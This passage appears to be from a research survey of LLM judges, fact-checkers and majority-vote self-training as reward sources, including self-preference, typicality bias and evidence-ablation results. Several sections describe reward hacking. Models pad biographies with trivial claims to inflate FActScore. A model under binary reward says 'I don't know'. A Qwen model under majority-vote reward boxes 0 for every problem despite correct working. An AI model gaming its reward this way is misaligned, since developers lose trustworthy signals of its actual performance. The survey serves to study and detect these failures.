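Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation. In cases where a judge's own answer had lost, they measured how much more likely the judge was to vote for that answer than for another model's losing answer to the same question, substituted in its place. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 was 18 percentage points *less* likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones.

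Some self-preference remained, especially on MMLU and among Qwen models. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong MMLU answers an average vote probability of 62.0%, 19.3 points more than it gave the replacements. That comparison used only 50 questions, but Llama-3.3-70B had a similar gap of 23.3 points on 58 questions.

A judge could pass this test and still approve answers because they are likely. If several models make the same common mistake and the judge accepts it from all of them, the judge has no self-preference but is still approving a wrong answer. The control therefore subtracts any preference for common mistakes along with general incompetence. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Since the final answers are the same in that version, the remaining preference probably comes from how an answer is written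 or from the judge recognizing its own work.

### Self-preference at matched perplexity

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges narrower questions, such as whether a response contains no commas or whether a program passes a particular test. The correct verdicts could be determined automatically. For each of 12 judges, they divided the false-positive rate on the judge's own outputs by the average rate on outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

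On IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and few were clearly distinguishable from 1. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, GPT-5 wrongly approved its own programs on 128 of the 337 tests they failed, or 38%. Its average wrong-approval rate for programs by unrelated models was 1.9%, so the ratio was about 20.

Models that program well make subtler mistakes, which could inflate this ratio. Pombal and colleagues therefore paired GPT-5 with one other model at a time and counted only tests that both programs failed. GPT-5 still approved its own program 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's, though with wide margins of error. The difficulty of the tests is therefore an unlikely explanation. But GPT-5 may have misread a problem the same way when writing its program and when judging it.

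They also tested whether familiarity explains the bias. For nine open-weight judges, they sorted all outputs into four equal groups by the judge's perplexity and recalculated the ratio within each group. In the most familiar (lowest-perplexity) group, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench (medical conversations) and 0.94 on IFEval. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs for their ratios to be reliable.

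The LiveCodeBench result is evidence that perplexity doesn't fully explain self-preference, at least for code. But the matching is coarse, so a judge's own outputs could still be more familiar to it than the others in the same group. GPT-5 is again missing because its probabilities aren't public. On the other two benchmarks, little or no self-preference was left to explain. *Who Judges Matters* reports an intermediate result, in which adjusting for log-probability removed 61% of the judges' preference for their own model family.

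Recognition may contribute too. When Pombal and colleagues asked the nine judges which outputs were their own, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 for the judges' own outputs that they recognized and 0.72 for those they didn't. But a judge may recognize a program because it would have solved the problem the same way, so this result doesn't separate the effect of recognition from the effect of a shared mistake.

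Results differ on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. After subtracting their control, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and Qwen models tended to get worse. In Pombal and colleagues' IFEval experiment, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its default to high reasoning effort increased its accuracy from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63. These results are compatible if reasoning helps a judge catch other models' mistakes more than its own. For training, the overall false-positive rate matters as well as the ratio, so a judge that reasons could still be the better choice.

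A more direct test of familiarity would check whether a judge approves other models' wrong answers more often when those answers have low perplexity. None of these studies reports that comparison.

### Typicality bias in human ratings

The evidence on reward models is less direct, and comes mainly from the human ratings they learn from. Zhang and colleagues call people's preference for familiar text typicality bias, and estimated it from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They then fitted a model of which response people rated more helpful:

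$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\ell_i-\ell_j)}}$$

Here $\ell$ is a response's average log-probability per token under a base model, which has only learned to predict text. If $\alpha$ is zero, familiarity makes no difference. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

With the Llama estimate, a familiarity advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a response's odds of winning by 1.42, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 59%. That advantage corresponds to a perplexity lower by a factor of about 1.85. Going from one standard deviation less familiar than the rival to one standard deviation more familiar raises the chance by 17 percentage points, or by 19 with the GLM estimate. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching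 on it, $\alpha$ was 0.46 to 0.49.

The responses were matched on correctness, so the familiar ones probably didn't win only because they were more accurate. But they weren't matched on clarity, completeness or length. Predictable text may be easier to follow, and a rater who prefers it for that reason isn't making a mistake. The main comparison also leaves out pairs of a familiar wrong answer and an unfamiliar right one, so the estimate gives little evidence of how often people would choose the wrong answer.

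A second test covers more data but has weaker controls. Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and checked how often five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability. Agreement ranged from about 52% to 62%, against 50% by chance. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the preferences instead of people, it was 58% to 60%. Since these pairs weren't matched on correctness, some of the agreement could arise because better responses are more probable.

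The sharpening formula predicts that a reward model that learns this bias will make a policy's outputs less varied. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, and found that variety fell. Typicality bias could explain the fall, but so could other causes. *Where Does Output Diversity Collapse in Post-Training?* (2026) found that some model families lose most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. That stage uses no preference ratings, so typicality bias in the ratings can't explain the loss.

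### Recovering variety with a different prompt

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, a method that changes only the prompt. When they asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, it gave the same joke each time, because one particular joke was the most likely reply. They then asked for five jokes with their probabilities. The most likely reply to this request for a whole distribution is a varied list.

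The table compares this with asking for a single response and asking for a list without probabilities. The automatic score is 100 for completely dissimilar responses and 0 for identical ones. The human score runs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | Automatic: single | Automatic: list | Automatic: list with probabilities | Human: single | Human: list | Human: list with probabilities |
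| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Variety rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 on the automatic score, but more than half of each increase came from asking for a list. In the human ratings, asking for probabilities accounted for more of the increase for poems and stories, but not for jokes. Larger models benefited more, while smaller ones sometimes wrote worse responses. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling had no clear advantage over simply asking for all the answers. After 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o had covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

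In the comparison across stages of training, Verbalized Sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. Much of the variety that seems to disappear in post-training is therefore still available from the model. However, the method doesn't change the verifier, and when a question has one right answer, a more varied list helps only if something can pick it out.

### Models that vary too much

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, dispute the idea that language models are always too uniform. They measure uniformity by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If $p(a)$ is the share of people who give answer $a$ and $q(a)$ is the model's probability for it, their collision ratio is

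$$R=\frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

Suppose people are evenly split on a yes-or-no question, so two of them agree half the time. If a model says "yes" 90% of the time, two of its answers match 82% of the time, and $R$ is 1.64. A ratio above 1 means that the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means that it is too diverse. (A ratio of 1 doesn't make the answers right. If 90% of people say "yes" and the model says "yes" 10% of the time, $R$ is still 1.)

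Supervised fine-tuning on a limited sample can cause errors in either direction. Let $b(a)$ be the model's error in the probability of answer $a$, averaged over repeated training runs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-1=\frac{\text{variance}+\sum_a b(a)^2+2\sum_a p(a)\,b(a)}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

The variance measures how much the model's probability for each answer varies between runs, summed over all answers. The first two terms are never negative, so they make the model more uniform. The third is negative when the model underestimates common answers, and it can be large enough to make the model too diverse. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the two matching probabilities differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$, so a model that is close enough to the human distribution must have nearly the right variety.

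On three opinion surveys, three of the four small chat models tested began with typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After about 3,000 examples of human answers, all four were within 10% of 1 on every survey. Small amounts of data could make the ratio worse, and one model's rose to 2.22 on one survey before recovering. On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models too diverse and both Gemma models too uniform. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four toward 1.

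The Qwen result is less clear than it looks because the human programs had all passed their tests, while the model-written programs only had to be valid Python. Programs can be wrong in many ways, so some of the extra variety in the model-written programs may come from mistakes.

These experiments are good evidence that language models can avoid low variety. They don't contradict the findings on typicality bias, because the models learned from examples of human answers instead of from ratings. Skobelev and colleagues note that the effects of a biased preference reward would persist even with unlimited ratings, since more ratings would only make the reward model reproduce the raters' bias more accurately.

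## Evidence from automated fact-checkers

A judge that favors familiar text may have little other information to use. An automated fact-checker looks up evidence for each claim, so its verdicts should depend less on how familiar the claim is. Researchers have tested this by hiding the evidence, deleting it or replacing it with false evidence.

### How a text becomes a score

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern for most later checkers. A language model splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. The checker then retrieves passages from a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, and labels each fact "supported" or "not supported". Averaging the labels gives the text's factual precision. If the checker labels $S$ of the $n$ claims "supported", then

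$$P=\frac{S}{n}$$

Human annotators found that ChatGPT's biographies had an average precision of 58%. Precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) changed several steps. It extracts only claims that evidence could settle, skipping advice, opinions and fiction. It then uses each claim as a web search query and decides whether the results support it. In a study of this last step, human annotators could also label a claim contradicted or undecided.

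Prior-driven approval can enter at the last step, if the model hardly uses the search results.

### Claim-only tests

The earliest tests gave verifiers no evidence. FEVER, a dataset from 2018, contains 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia, each labeled "supports", "refutes" or "not enough info". In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained the language model BERT on the claims alone. It chose the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for giving every claim the same label.

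Much of this came from wording. The people who wrote FEVER's false claims often did so by negating true ones, and 83% of the training claims containing "did not" were labeled "refutes". World knowledge seems to have mattered less. A simpler classifier scored 57.3% with word representations that carried some of this knowledge and 54.1% with random ones.

A high score from the claims alone shows that a shortcut exists, but a checker that is also given evidence doesn't necessarily rely on that shortcut. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), another model scored 61.5% on FEVER from the claims alone and 88.9% with the evidence.

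Schuster and colleagues therefore built a symmetric test set, in which the claim alone does not indicate the correct verdict. One original pair consists of the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a sentence that confirms it. They wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence in which he is American, then paired each claim with each piece of evidence. Each claim is supported in one pair and contradicted in another, so a checker that reads only claims gets exactly half of the four pairs right.

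Three checkers trained on FEVER scored 81% to 86% on its ordinary supported and refuted claims, but only 56% to 59% on the new pairs. Even so, the checkers made some use of the evidence. A checker that read only the claim and got the original pair right would get one of the three new pairs right, or 33%. The best of the three checkers scored 58.7% on the new pairs, and it had judged every original pair correctly because Schuster and colleagues chose the originals from its successes. Giving more weight to training examples that broke the wording patterns raised the other two checkers' scores on the new pairs by about 3 points, but somewhat lowered accuracy on ordinary claims.

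### Deleting the evidence that a checker cites

Modern checkers are usually large language models, which store far more facts than BERT did. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had such models label a claim and cite the sentences that settled it. They deleted those sentences, asked again, and repeated this four times. Once the evidence is gone, the right response is "not enough information", so the share of claims still given their original correct label should fall to about zero. The table shows that share on FEVER, calculated from the study's scores.

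| Checker | All evidence | After one deletion | After four deletions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning with deletions | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The figures after one deletion probably overstate the problem, because a document may still contain other good evidence that the checker didn't cite. Such evidence is less likely to remain after four deletions, yet GPT-4o-mini and the original Llama still gave many of their earlier verdicts.

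Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama the most accurate checker with evidence, but removing the evidence had almost no effect on its performance. None of its training examples had the label "not enough information", so training didn't teach it to use that label. Guessing between the other two labels would be right only about half the time, so to reach 86% accuracy with the evidence removed, the model must have used its memory, the wording of the claims or whatever was left of the documents. An audit that measured only accuracy would have ranked this checker above the original Llama.

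The last row shows Deng and colleagues' proposed remedy. They trained the model on each claim both with and without its evidence, teaching it to answer "not enough information" when the evidence was missing. This training had the same effect on three other datasets, though on one of them, Climate-FEVER, accuracy with all the evidence was 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning. Part of that difference may be an artifact, because the researchers left out claims for which "not enough information" was the right answer, so every such answer counted as an error.

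### Evidence against what the checker believes

In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the checker's memory was usually right. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, also tested cases where it was wrong. Without providing evidence, they repeatedly asked seven models whether a claim was true, and counted a model as confident if it always gave the same answer. Then they supplied evidence and asked again.

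When a model was confident and wrong, correct evidence changed its verdict in only 25% to 44% of cases, depending on the model. When it was wrong but uncertain, the range was 27% to 67%, and every model corrected itself more often than when it was confident. Overturning a strong prior should take more evidence, but this evidence was supposed to be enough to settle the claim. The result is direct evidence that the models' priors drive their verdicts, in the case that matters most for training.

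However, GPT-4o-mini gave up its confident verdicts more often when they were correct. It gave up a confident correct verdict 60% of the time when it saw false evidence, but a confident wrong one only 25% of the time when it saw correct evidence. This may be because GPT-4o wrote the false evidence to mislead, so that evidence may have addressed the claim more directly than the real evidence did. Sun and colleagues count resistance to false evidence as a strength, but it would be a fault in a checker instructed to go by the evidence, as it was in the judges that ignored swapped reference answers.

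A second test used 3,995 true claims about events after the models' training, all of which the models had initially called false. Given correct evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash still rejected 74% of them, while Llama 3 8B rejected 3%. Llama's result is hard to interpret because every claim was true, so a checker that approved anything with evidence attached would have rejected none.

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, changed the evidence less directly, by having Llama 3.1 write a supporting, refuting or neutral document about each claim and using that document to search for evidence. About half of the evidence retrieved with each type of document was unique to that type, yet the final verdicts stayed stable. The checker may have been relying on memory, but different evidence about the same claim can also point to the same verdict. When given no evidence, the model answered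 "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half the claims and gave a verdict on the rest.

### Why a checker needs an undecided label

If a search finds nothing relevant, a checker that can answer only "true" or "false" has to choose whichever answer was more likely before the search, however well it reasons. Sun and colleagues allowed only these two answers in their main experiments.

Searches often find nothing that contradicts a false claim. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, give the example of a claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. Nobody publishes an article saying that vaccine production will not kill sharks until the rumor has spread. They studied how professional fact-checkers had refuted 75 false claims. The fact-checkers found evidence against the claim itself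 in only 20 cases. In 49, they relied on knowing where the claim came from, for instance that it was based on a satirical article or a misread law. An automated checker that searches only for the claim's content can't do this, and for most such claims it could justify only a verdict of "undecided".

The absence of a claim from a source can be evidence against it if we would expect the source to mention it. Min and colleagues' annotators rejected the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934) because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions the other. But this works only for sources that are fairly complete.

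A checker that can label claims undecided still needs a rule for scoring those claims, and the choice of rule matters a great deal. In Song and colleagues' study of 320 claims from model-written texts, annotators labelled 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 undecided.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undecided counts as wrong | 176/320 | 55% |
| Leave undecided claims out | 176/185 | 95% |
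| Undecided counts as right | 311/320 | 97% |

Song and colleagues chose the first rule, merging "contradicted" and "undecided" because contradictions were rare. When used as a reward, this rule favors well-documented facts over obscure ones, even if the checker always interprets its evidence correctly, and the third rule favors claims that nobody can check.

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) count false and unverifiable claims separately. They had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, they found 68.4% of the claims true, 1.2% false and 30.5% unverifiable. A checker that could only label claims true or false would have reported an error rate of about 32% if it counted the unverifiable claims as false, or about 1% if it counted them as true.

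### Claims that are true but not worth making

The problems so far come from checkers returning verdicts that the evidence doesn't justify, but factual precision has a weakness even when every verdict is correct. Suppose one answer makes three trivial claims, all true, and another makes ten specific claims, seven of them true. The first scores 1.0 and the second 0.7. Improving the checker can't change these scores, because its Youden's J is already 1.

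Scoring an answer by its average precision rewards safe claims. If $S$ of an answer's $n$ claims are right, adding a claim that has probability $q$ of being right changes the expected precision from $S/n$ to $(S+q)/(n+1)$, which is an improvement only if $q$ is greater than $S/n$. A policy can therefore raise its score by dropping its least certain claims or by adding safe ones, and no answer can score higher than a single claim that is certain to be true. The safest claims tend to be those true of almost anyone, so the policy ends up choosing claims by their prior probability even though the checker doesn't judge them that way.

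Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that FActScore is easy to exploit. They trained models to write biographies full of trivial statements or repetitions, then used FActScore to score the biographies.

| Biographies by | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to be uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
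| GPT-2, trained to be uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, beat the ordinary Mistral model by 28 points while conveying almost nothing.

The proposed remedy, Core, filters claims before they reach the checker. A second model estimates how probable each claim is given statements that are true of nearly any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person breathes". The claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability, so an unsurprising claim gets almost no weight. To remove paraphrases, Core then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. The ordinary biographies lost only about 4 points, while the padded ones lost 47 or more. But the score still measures precision, so an answer with one specific fact in which the policy has high confidence could score 100%.

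VeriScore tries to fix the problem by counting claims. It sets a target number $K$, typically the median number of claims in models' answers to similar questions, and defines recall as $R=\min(S/K,1)$. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With $K=7$, the three trivial claims score 0.60 and the ten specific ones 0.82, so the specific claims rank higher, as they should. But ten trivial claims would score 1.0, because recall depends only on the number of true claims, not their value. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this measure as its main metric for long answers, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

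### Training on factuality scores

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on a reward with up to three parts:

$$r=\frac{S}{n+1}+\lambda\ln(1+S)+\mu\,w$$

The first part is nearly the precision, the second is a bonus for detail, and $w$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model. The experiments tested different values of the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ on six sets of questions. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

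| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and a small detail bonus | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Precision, preference and a large detail bonus | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone increased the number of supported claims, possibly because the $+1$ in the denominator gives one true claim a score of only 0.5, while thirty score 0.97. But the policy's answers became less relevant. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The detail bonus made this worse by rewarding more true statements of any kind. Adding the preference term largely fixed the problem and lowered precision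 by less than 2 points.

Only automatic graders, not people, checked the answers behind these results. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for training and evaluation, which guards against the quirks of any one model, but both stages used the VeriScore method.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a binary reward instead of an average. An answer gets 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They compared this model with a version trained on the share of supported claims. The share of unsupported claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with the binary reward and to 40.6% with the share-based reward. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges general helpfulness, the original model scored 54.7, the binary version 53.9 and the share-based version 42.2.

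In biographies, the binary version made 13.6 claims on average instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.6 instead of 8.8), so the reduction was almost entirely in incorrect claims.

The binary reward probably discourages padding because adding safe claims doesn't increase it. If an answer's claims are independent, the chance that all of them are right is the product of their probabilities. A claim that is certain to be true multiplies this product by 1, whereas under a precision reward it raises the average. Dropping a doubtful claim helps under both rewards. The KL penalty gives the policy a reason to keep the correct details it already had.

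Under the binary reward, a model can earn full reward on every question by replying "I don't know", because that reply contradicts no document. On PopQA, the trained model gave this reply 55% of the time when the instructions allowed it. Wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 per 100 questions, while right answers fell only from about 20 to 18. When the model had to answer, it was as accurate as before, so it had not lost the knowledge. Only the KL penalty discouraged it from saying "I don't know" to everything. With a weaker penalty, the model learned to earn the reward with very short, uninformative answers.

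## Training runs in which the model's own majority is the verifier

A fact-checker compares an answer with documents from outside the policy, but some training methods use the policy's own most common answer as the reference. The verifier then rewards an answer only for being likely under the policy. These rewards don't require an answer key, which is why developers use them, and they often work well for a while.

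Each training step goes as follows:

1. Sample several answers to each question in a batch, typically between 8 and 64.
2. Extract the final answers and find the most frequent one.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary algorithm such as GRPO.
5. Repeat with samples from the updated policy, so that the labels change along with it.

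### Two possible answers and nine samples

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the policy gives the right one 40% of the time. In a group of nine samples, the right answer wins the vote if it comes up at least five times:

$$\sum_{c=5}^{9}\binom{9}{c}\,0.4^{c}\,0.6^{9-c}\approx 0.27$$

About 73% of groups reward the wrong answer, but if the policy is right 60% of the time, about the same share reward the right one.

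Within one group, the vote approves every response with the majority answer and rejects every response with the other, so Youden's J is 1 if the majority is right and −1 if it is wrong. J averages −0.47 for the policy that is right 40% of the time and +0.47 for the one that is right 60% of the time. In Rad and colleagues' theory, whether training helps depends on the sign of J, which here depends on the policy itself.

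Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, derive the expected change under GRPO, leaving out the KL penalty. Let $p$ be the probability of the right answer, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $C$ the number of right answers among $K$ samples, where $K$ is odd:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,p(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\mathrm{sign}\!\left(C-\tfrac{K}{2}\right)\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right]$$

The standard deviation of the rewards in the group is 0.50 for a 5–4 split, 0.31 for an 8–1 split and zero for a unanimous vote, so the policy learns nothing from a unanimous vote.

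| Policy is right | Majority of nine is right | Average J | Expected change in $p$, divided by $\eta$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2% | −0.96 | −0.052 |
| 40% | 27% | −0.47 | −0.048 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 73% | +0.47 | +0.048 |
| 80% | 98% | +0.96 | +0.052 |

When a policy gives the right answer exactly half the time, the groups that reward the right answer and those that reward the wrong one cancel out. This balance is unstable, because any move away from one half makes the next move in the same direction more likely. Taking more samples doesn't help a policy that starts below one half, because the majority of a larger group is more likely to match the policy's most common answer, which is wrong. With 65 samples instead of nine, a policy that is right 40% of the time would produce a correct majority only about 5% of the time.

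### Convergence to the initial majority answer

With more than two possible answers, an answer can win the vote with a small share of the responses, as long as every other answer has a smaller share. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem that assumes the majority answer stays the same throughout training, which holds if the groups are large enough, and that its probability rises at every step. Under these assumptions, the probability of that answer converges geometrically to 1, meaning that the remaining probability shrinks by a constant factor per step. Responses that reach this answer in different ways keep their relative probabilities, and the probability of all other responses falls to zero. *PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes majority-vote reward as an extreme form of sharpening.

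He et al. tested the assumptions on four mathematics problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer never changed. On one problem, its probability rose from 6.6% to 99.0% in 50 steps.

The theorem is more convincing about where training ends up than about how fast it gets there. It says the remaining probability shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per step, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. That would be about right if each step reached the KL-regularized optimum, but a real update goes only part of the way. At $\beta=0.001$, a common setting, the factor is $e^{-1000}$, which would mean convergence in a single step. But on the problem that started at 6.6%, the remaining probability shrank by only about 9% per step between steps 25 and 50. Assuming that the probability rises also doesn't rule out its stalling below 1, although none of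 the four problems showed any sign of this.

In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in its existing top answer.

### Predicting which answer will win

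The assumption of a stable majority is weakest when two answers start out nearly tied and the groups are small. A few lucky votes can then decide the outcome. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derive the probability that the runner-up wins:

$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the starting probabilities of the two leading answers, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\eta$ is now the effective step size, the learning rate times how strongly an update moves the gap between the two answers. The constant $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. Most of this noise comes from early votes, because the gap later grows too large for a few votes to reverse.

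For two answers, nine samples and updates that aren't divided by the standard deviation, $\bar\sigma$ is about 0.46. If the answers start at 52% and 48%, the runner-up wins about 29% of runs at a step size of 0.1 and 4% at 0.01. If they start at 60% and 40%, it wins well under 1% of runs at either step size, even though it wins 27% of the majority votes at the start. A single vote for the runner-up moves the policy only slightly, and later votes usually reverse the change.

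This formula assumes that each answer has its own adjustable score. In a neural network, all answers depend on the same parameters, so an update that lowers a third answer can also lower one of the two leading answers. Hwang and colleagues found that the formula failed badly on real models, and fitted the outcomes only if they multiplied the step size by 12 to 40. They therefore measured, before training, how changing one answer's score affects the others, and used those measurements to simulate how the answers compete.

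Hwang and colleagues tested the simulation on three models, each with 500 multiple-choice questions that had ten options. The simulation was better at predicting whether the initial leader would win than a statistical model they had fitted to the outcomes. In the 1,792 cases where a run continued after one answer had reached 95%, no other answer ever overtook it. This is strong evidence that the start of training largely determines the result, at least for one-letter answers. They didn't test long reasoning, and they don't claim that the probabilities are well calibrated.

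A developer could use such predictions to find the questions where a label would make the most difference. For one of the models, the most common answer was wrong and the second most common was right on 113 of the 500 questions. On those questions, the policy has its best chance of learning the right answer when the vote is noisy.

### Early gains and later collapse

Majority-vote training on a whole dataset usually improves accuracy at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. At its peak, majority-vote training on each set roughly doubled the model's original accuracy. On two of the sets, it matched training with the correct answers.

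On DAPO, the third and hardest set, with about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped at the same moment. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. The same decline appeared on one of the easier sets after more than two passes through the data.

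He et al. saw the same rise and fall with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, and nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. Among seven models they compared, those that took longest to collapse tended to gain the most from ordinary training with correct answers, which suggests that their common answers were good to begin with.

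Small datasets were an exception. In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues saw collapse with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. Shafayat and colleagues found similar stability when they trained on a test set of 30 problems. Both groups suspect that a model can settle on a separate answer for each of a few problems without changing its general behavior. Once every vote is unanimous, the reward also stops changing the model.

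Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided the collapse by stopping training when accuracy peaked on a small labeled set, training on only the easiest third of the problems, or taking all the labels from the original model and never updating them. Fixed labels work because the policy can no longer raise its reward by changing what counts as right, but training still rewards wrong answers wherever the original model's label was wrong.

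### One answer for every question

The collapse on DAPO differs from the lock-in that Hwang and colleagues predict. In lock-in, the policy settles on one answer to each question, and some of those answers are right, whereas in the collapse it settles on the same answer for every question. Both earn full reward because the reward depends only on whether responses to the same question agree.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, report that this happened when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with its own majority answer as the label. Accuracy improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps.

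The paper includes two responses from step 846 that received the full reward of 1 despite wrong final answers. One problem asks how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. The model correctly calculates 68.4 grams, then boxes 0 as its final answer. The other asks for the top speed of a wheel under a driving torque $\tau_0$ and a friction torque of $k$ times its speed. The model correctly derives $\tau_0/k$, then again boxes 0.

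The model could still do the physics, but the reward had disconnected its final answer from that work. A developer who read only the reasoning or watched only the reward would have missed the failure, because the reasoning still solved the problems and the reward was perfect. Either developer could have caught it without an answer key by tracking how often the same final answer appeared across *different* questions.

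Testing the verifier with a constant answer before training would not have revealed the risk of this collapse. The verifier would have rejected 0 on any question where most of the untrained policy's responses gave another answer, so it would have passed the test. After the collapse, the same verifier approves 0 every time. Audits of an external judge are less prone to this problem, because the judge stays the same while the policy changes.

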